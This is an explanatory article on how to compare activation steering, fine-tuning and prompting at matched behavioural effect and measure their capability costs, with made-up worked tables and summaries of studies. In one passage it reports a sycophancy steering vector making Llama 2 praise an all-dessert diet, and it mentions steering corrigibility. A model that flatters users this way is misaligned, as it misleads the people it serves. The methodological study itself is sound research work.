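# Comparing steering and fine-tuning at equal behavioural effect: how to measure what they cost in capability

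## How steering and fine-tuning change a model, and what they can damage

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People often want to change one aspect of a model's behaviour, such as making it refuse dangerous requests more often or stopping it from agreeing with whatever a user claims. They can write an instruction into the prompt. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights, the numbers set by training. Or they can steer it, which leaves the prompt and weights unchanged but alters the numbers the model computes while it runs. Any such deliberate change is called an intervention.

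An intervention can change a model's behaviour as intended and still make the model worse at something else, such as arithmetic. A method that barely changes the behaviour will usually seem fairly harmless, so a fair comparison of capability loss requires adjusting every method to the same behavioural effect before measuring the loss.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.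 *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs, but in work on steering the word mostly means the contents of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, lists 32 blocks and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token for Llama 2 7B Chat, an open chat model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain that after the last block, a final matrix converts the last vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the model draws its next token from them.

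The additive design makes steering possible. Adding a vector to the stream at a middle layer can change the whole reply, because every later block takes the altered sum as its input. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

### Steering vectors and contrastive activation addition

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. The most common way to make one is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues' *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They started from two-option questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, one question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with the options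 (A) yes and (B) no. The positive copy of the text ends in "A" and the negative copy ends in "B", but the two are otherwise identical.

They ran the model on both copies, recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer at the position of the answer letter, and subtracted the negative recording from the positive one. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

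Whatever the two copies share, such as the subject of the question, should largely cancel in the subtraction, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise that any single pair contributes. To steer, one adds the vector to the stream at that layer, at every token position after the user's prompt:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the original activation and α is the coefficient, the number that multiplies the vector.

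For example, suppose the stream has only two numbers. The first pair gives (3, 1) for the positive copy and (1, 2) for the negative, a difference of (2, −1). The second pair gives (2, 4) and (0, 3), a difference of (2, 1). The average difference is v = (2, 0), because the first numbers match and the second numbers cancel. With α = 1.5, steering adds (3, 0), so an activation of (1, 5) becomes (4, 5).

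Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and asked Llama 2 7B Chat about a plan to eat only dessert. With α = 2 at layer 13, the reply called the plan a great idea, while with α = −2 it recommended a balanced diet.

The coefficient alone does not show how strong the steering is. The length of v differs between behaviours and layers, and the typical size of the stream differs between layers and models, so α = 1 can be a small change in one case and a large one in another. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the stream at that layer. Even this ratio does not determine what the model will do. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) observes that CAA ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so the same α can produce different levels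 of the behaviour in different conversations.

### Other routes to the same change

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In full fine-tuning, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts every weight to make a set of example answers more probable. The examples can be the same ones used to make a steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on their own two-option questions. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two graphics processors, while making a steering vector took less than five minutes on one.

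Adjusting every weight is expensive for a large model, and many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take a weight matrix W₀ that turns an input x into an output h = W₀x. LoRA leaves W₀ frozen and adds a second term:

h = W₀x + BAx

A and B are two thin matrices, and training changes only them. The rank r is the narrow dimension that they share. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) the number of trainable weights per matrix is r times the sum of the input and output widths. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and a rank of 8, that makes 65,536 trainable weights beside the 16.8 million in W₀, or about 0.4%. B starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly as it was, and anyone who has merged BA into the weights can later subtract it to get the original back. (LoRA has a scaling constant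 that its literature also writes as α. It has nothing to do with the steering coefficient.)

Prompting changes the model's input and does not directly change its weights or activations. It usually takes the form of a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message. Wu (2025) gives the example in *On representation steering* of telling a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. Prompting needs no training, but Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that the results are sensitive to wording and to the order of any examples in the prompt.

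Whether a method's strength can be adjusted after the intervention is made matters a good deal for a comparison at equal effect. The steering coefficient can take any value, including zero and negative values, and trying another value takes one more run of the model. Fine-tuning, with or without LoRA, produces a model with a single strength, which depends on the data, the learning rate and the number of training steps. To get half the effect, one can train again for fewer steps or multiply the finished weight change by a number, since steering and weight updates fit a common formula. A prompt has no coefficient to adjust, so its author can only reword it.

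Being able to adjust the strength of a change is different from being able to undo it. A prompt, for example, is easy to delete but hard to set to 60% of its strength. Ostermann and colleagues combine the two properties in their rating of "reversibility", which they define as how readily one can undo or adjust a change. Full fine-tuning rates poorly on it, while prompting, LoRA and steering rate well.

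### Why a narrow change can do damage elsewhere

All of these methods also act on inputs unrelated to the behaviour they target. CAA, for example, adds its vector at every token after the prompt, so a vector meant to change sycophancy is also added while the model does long division. Elhage and colleagues note that a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Different pieces of information therefore end up sharing directions, and a push along one direction may well change several things at once. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger coefficients made the text worse, as judged by both human readers and GPT-4, so they restricted the range they used. They suggested that steering at fewer, better chosen positions might improve the trade-off.

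Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every task, so training that makes one kind of answer more likely can degrade what the model learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. LoRA restricts the form of the change, but the extra term BAx is still added for every input. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but the instruction precedes every question, even when it is irrelevant.

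Steering and fine-tuning can each plausibly damage a model, but we can't tell from the mechanisms which does more damage. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering can instil a behaviour without broadly affecting general capabilities, and so avoid much of the forgetting that comes with fine-tuning. They may be right, but they draw on results from separate studies, call their ratings indicative, and point out that few researchers have compared the two methods directly.

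### Measuring the behaviour and the capability

A behavioural measure is a number for how strongly a model shows the target behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free-form replies from 1 to 10. Raj computes a score without a judge. He converts the logits of the two answers to each question into probabilities that sum to one, then averages, over all questions, the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. The effect of an intervention is the change in the measure relative to the untouched model.

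Many studies report effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. When only two answers are considered, this equals the difference between their logits, z⁺ − z⁻. Log-odds make differences near certainty easier to see than probabilities do. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the log-odds from 0 to about 2.2, and raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 raises them by a similar amount, to about 4.6.

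A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, used to score a model. Two come up very often in this field. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps. The model writes out its working, and its solution counts as correct if the final answer is right.

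Writing out the working makes a large difference on GSM8K. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 6 billion weights to give the final answer with no intermediate steps, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. An intervention that makes replies very short could plausibly cause a similar drop on GSM8K while barely affecting MMLU, which needs only a single letter.

Capability loss is the untouched model's score on such a benchmark minus the changed model's score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of ln(P/Q) under the first distribution, P, where Q is the second. Applied to next-token probabilities before and after an intervention, it is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions differ more, but it does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

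### Two curves

Any comparison of methods needs two curves for each method. The dose-response curve plots the behavioural effect against the strength of the intervention, and the other plots the benchmark score against the same strength.

A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows why both are necessary. A team wants a chat model to stop endorsing users' false claims. It builds a steering vector and tries five coefficients. At each one, it counts the false claims the model endorses and runs both benchmarks.

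| Coefficient α | False claims endorsed | Effect (fall, in points) | MMLU score | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 64% | 78% |
| 1 | 49% | 11 | 64% | 77% |
| 2 | 30% | 30 | 63% | 72% |
| 3 | 18% | 42 | 61% | 55% |
| 4 | 15% | 45 | 52% | 21% |

If the team looked only at behaviour and MMLU, it would probably choose α = 3, which lowers endorsements by 42 points and MMLU by 3. But that setting also lowers GSM8K by 23 points. Raising α from 3 to 4 lowers endorsements by only 3 more points and GSM8K by another 34. If an effect of 30 points is enough, the team could stop at α = 2 and lose only 6 points on GSM8K. A reported capability loss of 6 or 23 points therefore means little without the size of the behavioural change that came with it.

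Small differences in such a table also call for caution, because a benchmark is a sample of questions. Researchers usually give a score with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. On 1,000 problems, about the size of the GSM8K test set, a score of 78% has an interval of roughly 75.4% to 80.6%, so the one-point drop at α = 1 could easily be noise.

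## Why to compare at equal effect, and what else could be held equal

Suppose a team has two steering methods, A and B, for the same behaviour. It runs each at coefficients from 0 to 4 and records how strongly the model shows the behaviour and how accurately it answers a capability benchmark, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers are made up.

| Coefficient | A: behaviour | A: accuracy | B: behaviour | B: accuracy |
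|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

At coefficient 2, A lowers accuracy by 0.02 and B lowers it by 0.04, but B also raises the behaviour score further, to 0.65 compared with 0.40 for A. Suppose the team needs a score of 0.50. A reaches it at coefficient 3, where it lowers accuracy by 0.04. B reaches it between coefficients 1 and 2, and a straight line between those two rows puts the point at coefficient 1.25, where accuracy is 0.7825, a drop of about 0.018. At equal behaviour, A lowers accuracy by more than twice as much as B.

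The reversal holds across the whole table. B lowers accuracy at least as much as A at the same coefficient, but no more than A at any higher behaviour score that both methods reach. At a score of 0.60, for instance, A lowers accuracy by 0.08 and B by about 0.03. B changes both behaviour and accuracy more per unit of coefficient, so comparing the methods at equal coefficients makes B look worse.

### Coefficients have no common unit

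Coefficients are not comparable between models, partly because the size of the residual stream differs. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four open chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights, each at one layer near the middle. The average length (norm) of the residual stream at that layer was 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B, 10.4 in Mistral 7B, 267.1 in Qwen2.5 7B and 403.3 in Gemma 2 9B. A vector of length 8 is therefore about 85% as long as the stream in Llama and 2% as long in Gemma.

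Dividing by the norm equalises the size of the push relative to the stream but not its effect, which also depends on direction. In a control experiment at 109 steering settings, Raj replaced the learned vector with random directions of the same length, at the same layer and with the same coefficient. The learned vectors moved the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average in the intended direction, and the random ones moved it by almost nothing. Random directions are an extreme case, but two real steering vectors of equal length can also differ in effect, though by less.

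Methods also differ in which tokens they steer. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) add a steering vector only over a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes for a single token, and then let the model generate the rest without steering. Ordinary steering with the same vector and coefficient also adds the vector at every later token. Using the same coefficient therefore doesn't make the two interventions equally strong, and Zhu and Zhu compare how much capability each one preserves at similar levels of behavioural control.

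Similar methods can sometimes be compared on a common scale of strength. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses the angle through which a method turns the activations, from 0 to 180 degrees. However, one of the methods sets its angle only within a two-dimensional plane, and simple vector addition has no angle to set, so its coefficient runs from −10 to 10 instead. Fine-tuning and prompting cannot be measured on such a scale.

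### Iso-effect capability cost

Bhandari and Wade let the coefficient vary and hold the effect fixed. Let E(α) be the behavioural measure at coefficient α, and let E* be the target level, the value at which one wants to compare. The matched setting α* is the coefficient at which the method reaches that level, so E(α*) = E*. The iso-effect capability cost (IECC) is then

IECC = cap(0) − cap(α*)

where cap(α) is the score on a capability test at coefficient α. In the example above, with E* = 0.50, the matched setting is 3 for A and 1.25 for B, and the IECC is 0.04 for A and about 0.018 for B.

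Pharmacologists have the same problem, since ten milligrams of one painkiller may relieve as much pain as a hundred of another. They usually solve it by comparing side effects at doses that relieve pain equally well.

Bhandari and Wade tested whether steering does more damage to a quantized model, one whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. They ran each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. The two target behaviours were the sentiment of the generated text, which a trained classifier scored as negative, neutral or positive, and the length of the model's written reasoning, measured in tokens. They measured capability on 200 GSM8K problems.

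The length experiment used all four models, and the sentiment experiment used three. A trial run had shown that Gemma would need a range of coefficients roughly ten times as wide as the other models to reach a comparable change in sentiment, so its sentiment runs were postponed. Each remaining combination of model, behaviour and precision had five runs, with fresh examples for building the vector and fresh test questions each time, for a total of 105.

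At each precision they built a new steering vector from the same examples, as people who steer quantized models in practice would. They set the target effect to a fraction of the largest effect in the 16-bit run and found the coefficient at which each quantized version reached it. They then compared the capability losses by calculating IECC(quantized) − IECC(16-bit). If quantization makes a model respond more weakly to steering, this procedure gives it a larger coefficient, whereas a comparison at a fixed coefficient would make the less responsive model look more robust.

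IECC is measured from each model's own unsteered score, so it leaves out any capability the model lost before steering. That matters a lot for Mistral, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 36.5% at 4 bits without steering. The 4-bit model has less accuracy left to lose, and its IECC may look low partly for that reason. Bhandari and Wade recommend reporting the unsteered score next to every IECC. Comparing steering with fine-tuning on a single model mostly avoids the problem, because both methods start from the same unmodified model.

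### What an unmatched comparison can show

Many comparisons of steering with other methods use one setting per method without matching their behavioural effects. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) is one example, and it reports enough numbers to work out how the lack of matching affects its conclusion.

Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. It uses features, which are directions in a model's activations that researchers extract with a separate network (a sparse autoencoder) and label with a recognisable concept. The user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds features that distinguish them, and returns a list of edits to those features. They compared this with putting the description in the prompt, doing both, and a control that did neither.

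The experiment used 14 descriptions of behaviour, such as being funny, concise or misleading, and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, had to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
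|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.782 | 64.1% | 3.089 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 2.981 | 66.2% | 3.108 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.338 | 46.3% | 3.571 | 73.4% |
| Both together | 3.860 | 52.9% | 3.333 | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. Their headline figure is a fall in accuracy on the 8B model from 66% with prompting to 46% with Auto Steer. Capability loss should be measured from the control, and on that basis Auto Steer lost 17.8 points, which is still very large.

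The two methods did not change the behaviour by the same amount, though. On the 8B model, prompting raised the behaviour score by 0.20 and Auto Steer raised it by 0.56. On the 70B model, prompting raised it by only 0.02, against 0.48 for Auto Steer. The 70B result is therefore very weak evidence of how much capability the model would lose if prompting worked.

Sprejer and colleagues ran Auto Steer only at the strength its vendor recommends, so their data can't show how much accuracy the 8B model would lose if Auto Steer were turned down until its effect matched the prompt's. They list this as a limitation and say that a lower strength might preserve more of the model's accuracy. If the loss were proportional to the effect, it would be about 6 points, and prompting would still be the better choice. But losses often start small and then climb steeply, as they do for B in the made-up table,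 in which case the loss at matched effect could be close to zero.

Their results for individual descriptions also suggest that accuracy falls more when steering changes behaviour more. The unsteered models already sounded professional and diplomatic when they answered academic questions, so steering had little to add. With the diplomatic description, Auto Steer kept accuracy on the 8B model at 60.8%. The models were not funny or emotional to begin with. Steering changed those behaviours a great deal, and accuracy fell to 32.2% for the humorous description and 33.3% for the emotional one. Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the way steering acts on the model, since prompting for the same behaviours didn't cause it. They may be right, but prompting also had much less effect on average, so the size of the change could also explain the difference.

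An unmatched comparison is still useful to anyone who plans to use Auto Steer at its default strength, because it shows that they should expect a large loss of accuracy. It can also rank two methods when one changes the behaviour more and loses less accuracy. On the 8B model, Auto Steer plus a prompt changed the behaviour more than Auto Steer alone (by 1.08 against 0.56) and lost less accuracy (11.2 points against 17.8). Reducing the combination's strength until its effect matched that of Auto Steer alone would presumably not increase its accuracy loss, so matching is unlikely to change the order. On the 70B model, the combination had a smaller effect and lost less accuracy, so the unmatched comparison doesn't settle the order.

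### An equal capability budget

The effect is only one of the quantities that one could hold equal, and each choice suits a different question.

| Held equal | What one compares | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural effect | Capability cost | What does this much change in behaviour cost? |
| Largest allowed capability cost | Behavioural effect | How much change can one get for an acceptable loss? |
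| Disturbance on unrelated prompts | Behavioural effect | Does this vector do more than any equally disruptive push would? |
| Nothing (each method at its best setting) | A combined score | Which method produces the best replies overall? |

A capability budget is the largest loss in capability that is acceptable when choosing a setting. With a budget of 0.04, method A in the opening example reaches a behaviour score of 0.50 at coefficient 3, its highest allowed setting, while B again does better, reaching 0.65 at coefficient 2. This is the natural comparison for a company that wants as much of the behaviour as possible but can't ship a model with more than a small loss on its benchmarks.

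Raj builds his protocol around such budgets. He steers seven behaviours up and down in four models, which gives 56 cases. For each behaviour in each model, he first picks the layer based only on how well steering works there. He then tries nine coefficients from −2 to 2 and measures the change in accuracy on three benchmarks he wants to protect: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text).

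He does not use the measured change itself. For each benchmark k, he computes L_k(α), a lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy, which is a deliberately pessimistic estimate that allows for the limited number of questions. The worst of the three benchmarks counts:

C(α) = min L_k(α)

A coefficient α is allowed at budget ε if C(α) ≥ −ε. Raj selects the allowed coefficient with the right sign and the largest behavioural gain. The budgets are 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and α = 0 is always an option, so he may end up with no steering. He then tests the selected setting on fresh questions without changing it.

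The pessimistic estimate makes a small budget stricter than it sounds. Suppose a steering vector changes whether the model is right on 8% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower bound on the change in accuracy is more than a point below zero, so the setting fails a 1-point budget but passes a 3-point one. In Raj's experiment, the selection ended at α = 0 in 32 of 56 cases with a 1-point budget, in one case with 3 points and in none with 5. Raj notes that uncertainty from the limited number of questions may explain part of the difficulty at 1 point.

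Two methods held to the same limit on capability loss may lose different amounts. With a limit of 0.03 and only the coefficients in the opening table, A would stop at coefficient 2, with a loss of 0.02, and B would stop at coefficient 1, with a loss of 0.01. The comparison would then hold neither the effect nor the capability loss exactly equal. Testing more closely spaced coefficients reduces this problem.

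The budget can also be a limit on the share of faulty replies, rather than a number of benchmark points. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) compares activation steering with a new method that guides generation using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Activation steering produced many more replies that were incoherent or ignored the required format. When the comparison included only strengths at which fewer than 10% of replies had these faults, the two methods changed the behaviour by similar amounts. Applying the same limit to both methods therefore showed that the new method's advantage lay mostly in the quality of the text.

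### Equal disturbance on unrelated prompts

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compare steering vectors at strengths that change the model's output by the same amount on neutral prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. They measure this change, κ, as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, averaged over the prompts. For each vector, they search for the coefficient that brings κ to between 0.09 and 0.11. The search doesn't use the behavioural scores, so nobody can tune the coefficient to favour a particular vector.

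Why not just use vectors of equal length? For a small push, Luo and colleagues give the approximation

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where c is the coefficient, v is the vector, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the output probabilities respond to a small push in each direction. Take two vectors of length one, with vᵀFv equal to 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second. At the same coefficient, the second disturbs the output four times as much. To reach κ = 0.1, the first needs a coefficient of about 0.63 and the second about 0.32. Matching the length ignores this difference, and matching κ removes it.

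The comparison helps show whether a vector acts on the behaviour in particular or mostly disturbs the model in general. Luo and colleagues compared an anti-sycophancy steering vector in Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions at the same κ. Their behavioural score was the difference in logits between two answers. The steering vector raised the score by 4.23, and none of the random directions matched it. But the random directions still raised the score by 1.12 on average, so about a quarter (26.5%) of the steering vector's apparent effect did not depend on its direction.

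That figure comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model and may not be typical. Raj ran a similar control at his 109 settings, using random directions matched for disturbance on prompts about other behaviours. The random directions had an average effect close to zero.

Matching on κ lets the behavioural effect vary, and in the Qwen3-14B experiment the effects at equal κ differed almost fourfold. κ also can't easily replace a measure of capability loss, since harmless changes raise it too. It can miss harmful changes, because Luo and colleagues measure it over only 16 tokens, and some damage may show only as it builds up over a long solution. They say that the match depends on the choice of neutral prompts, the number of tokens and the model.

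### A combined score

A benchmark can also avoid the choice of what to hold equal by putting behaviour and quality into one number. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did this in a comparison of steering, fine-tuning and prompting on hundreds of concepts, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on three questions: how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I), and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

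score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A low rating lowers the harmonic mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the same score in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and state that it is zero if any rating is zero. A reply that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" fifty times can therefore score zero even if it is rated highly for mentioning the bridge.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions. They use half of them to find the coefficient with the highest overall score, and test that coefficient on the other half. Splitting the instructions keeps a method from benefiting from a lucky choice of coefficient. Choosing the coefficient by overall score means that each method is tested at its own best compromise, so they compare methods with different coefficients and different effects.

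Very different replies can get the same score, which is a problem when measuring capability loss. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 for concept, relevance and fluency give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, and so do ratings of 1, 2 and 2. The first reply shows the concept fully but only half answers the user, while the second answers the user but only half shows the concept. The score alone therefore doesn't distinguish a strong intervention with a side effect from a weaker one with none.

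The same thing happens in published averages. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines its ratings with a harmonic mean on a scale from 0 to 4, and also reports the concept rating separately. For broad personality traits in Gemma 2 9B, a steering vector and a prompt with three examples both get a combined score of 3.10, but the concept rating is 3.16 for the steering vector and 2.71 for the prompt. The steering vector produced clearly more of the trait and must have given up some relevance or fluency to do so.

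The order of averaging also affects the score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the AxBench procedure as taking the harmonic mean of each reply's ratings, then averaging over all replies. Suppose one reply is rated 2, 0 and 2 and another 2, 2 and 2. Their scores are 0 and 2, which average to 1. Averaging the ratings across replies first would give 2, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.5. Scoring each reply separately gives a lower score to a method that works well half the time and fails completely the other half, which is probably right.

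A combined score needs no target level, works for prompts that have no adjustable strength, and produces a single ranking. On AxBench, prompting ranked first and fine-tuning second. But the ranking depends on weighting the three ratings equally. Neither relevance nor fluency tests whether the model can still solve a mathematics problem, so a combined score can't replace a measurement of capability at a known effect.

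### When the curves cross

The main objection to comparing at one matched level is that the answer may depend on the level. Suppose a third method, C, reduces capability slightly as soon as it is switched on, then slowly reduces it further as the effect grows. A long system prompt might behave this way. These numbers, again made up, compare the capability lost with B and C:

| Behaviour score | Cost of B | Cost of C |
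|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 0.65 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.75 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.060 |

At a score of 0.50, B loses less capability than C, but at 0.75, C loses half as much as B. Two people who both matched the effect correctly would therefore recommend different methods if one reported only the first row and the other only the third.

Matching methods on a capability budget instead of on effect doesn't help, because it uses the same curve of capability loss against behaviour and just fixes the loss instead of the behaviour score. With a budget of 0.02, B reaches a score just above 0.50 and C falls short of that. With a budget of 0.05, C reaches 0.75 and B only about 0.67. If two curves cross, no single budget or target level can rank the methods for every purpose.

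The best reply is to report several levels. In this example, B would be the better choice for a mild change and C for a strong one, which is more useful to know than a single winner. Yang and colleagues go further and plot the whole curve for every method with an adjustable strength. A few levels are often enough, especially when the intended use already implies how much change is needed. It is better to choose the levels before looking at the capability scores, since anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the level that favours their own method.

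Capability losses can be compared only at effect levels that both methods can reach. In the opening example, A reaches at most 0.60 at the coefficients tested, so the table doesn't show how much capability would be lost at 0.75. Extending A's curve past its last point to estimate that loss would be guesswork. A method's failure to reach a level is also a result and should be reported.

Extra levels don't answer a further objection, which is that two methods can have the same average on a behavioural measure and still change the model in different ways. In the ratings that Sprejer and colleagues collected, replies clustered at 1 and 5, meaning that an intervention tended to work completely on a given question or not at all. An average of 3 could come from replies that all show the behaviour moderately, or from half that show it fully and half that don't show it. Whether two methods with the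 same average also match in behaviour depends on how one measures the behaviour.

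## Measuring the behaviour with a judge or a classifier

For open-ended text, the behavioural score usually comes from a person, a small trained classifier or another language model that judges each reply. A matched-effect comparison depends heavily on these ratings, because they determine how strongly each method is applied when capability is measured.

### How a judged score comes about

A judged score requires a set of prompts, the model's replies, a rubric and a judge. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models and had a language model score the replies for 67 behaviours. They took 16 prompts from each of six contexts, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour such as empathy or refusal can only appear if the prompt gives an opportunity for it. They generated four replies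 to each prompt at each of five steering coefficients.

The judge, Gemma-4-31B, then received a rubric for one behaviour at a time. The rubric contained a one-sentence definition, the user's request, the reply, and four rating levels, each with a description and a worked example. For most behaviours the answer was a number from 1 to 4. Ong and colleagues averaged the ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of taking the most likely rating. A probability of 0.6 on a rating of 3 and 0.4 on a rating of 4 therefore gives a score of 3.4. Averaging these scores over all replies at one coefficient gives one point on the dose-response curve.

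Scoring scales vary widely between studies. Yang and colleagues use scores of 0, 1 and 2. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) uses a scale of 0 to 10, and *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) uses 0 to 100.

### Classifiers and language-model judges

For their sentiment experiment, Bhandari and Wade used a classifier trained on Twitter posts and built on RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than the ones they steered. Such a classifier takes little compute to run and always gives the same text the same label. But it only measures what its training labels covered, so a team interested in empathy would need a different one. With a language-model judge, the team would only need a new rubric, which could also include instructions for handling gibberish. The sentiment classifier has no label for gibberish, so it has to label broken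 text negative, neutral or positive.

The choice of scorer can change the measured behaviour considerably. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares a Gemma 2 27B judge with two other scorers on the same steered replies. On 45,200 replies to harmful requests, the judge and a trained classifier agreed 94.9% of the time about whether the model had complied. This figure overstates their agreement because the model complied in only about a tenth of the replies, and two scorers with those rates would agree about 81% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74.

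Of 28,400 replies to harmless requests, the judge counted 46.3% as refusals, while a rule that searched for phrases such as "I cannot help" counted 34.4%. If the target were a 40% refusal rate, these two measures would lead to different coefficients.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A judge can be wrong and still give a correct match. Suppose a true share θ of replies shows the behaviour. The judge recognises a share q₁ of those replies (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects a share q₀ of the others (its specificity). The share it reports is

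p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that misses 10% of true cases and wrongly accepts 30% of the rest. With this judge, a true rate of 0.50 is measured as 0.60. If the judge has the same error rates on two methods whose true rates are both 0.50, it will measure both at 0.60. The team will report the wrong level, but the two methods will still be matched in behavioural effect.

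Now suppose the judge recognises 90% of true cases in replies from method A but only 75% in replies from method B, perhaps because B expresses the behaviour in unusual wording. The judge still gives A a score of 0.60 at a true rate of 0.50, but B doesn't reach that score until its true rate is 0.67. In the previous section's made-up table, A loses 0.04 of accuracy at a behaviour score of 0.50, and B loses 0.05 at 0.67. The team would conclude that B loses more accuracy than A, when at equal behaviour it loses less than half as much.

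Measurement error breaks the match between methods only if it differs from one method to another. When the aim is to increase a behaviour, an error that lowers one method's score causes that method to be matched at too high a setting, which overstates its capability loss. An error that raises the score does the opposite. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly argues that, in evaluation generally, comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because the judge's error rates may differ between models.

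*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 language-model judges on student essays, found that their severity differed by 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A harsh judge does little harm if it rates every method equally harshly. But a target of 3.5 out of 5 in one study isn't equivalent to 3.5 in another study that used a different judge, and a team that changes judges halfway through has to score everything again.

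### Broken text

Broken text is the most likely source of method-dependent error, because steering and prompting tend to damage text to different degrees. When Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 rate the coherence of replies for 50 behaviours, steered replies averaged 49.3 out of 100 and prompted replies about 88. The steering average covers all their trials and may include coefficients that nobody would use in practice, but a judge whose errors depend on coherence would clearly make different errors on the two methods.

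If half of a model's replies are incoherent and 80% of the coherent ones show the behaviour, a judge that gives every incoherent reply a zero will report a rate of 0.4. This correctly measures the share of all replies that are usable and show the behaviour. But it is the wrong measure for a comparison that counts the damage separately, because the incoherent replies then count twice, once as missing behaviour and once as lost capability.

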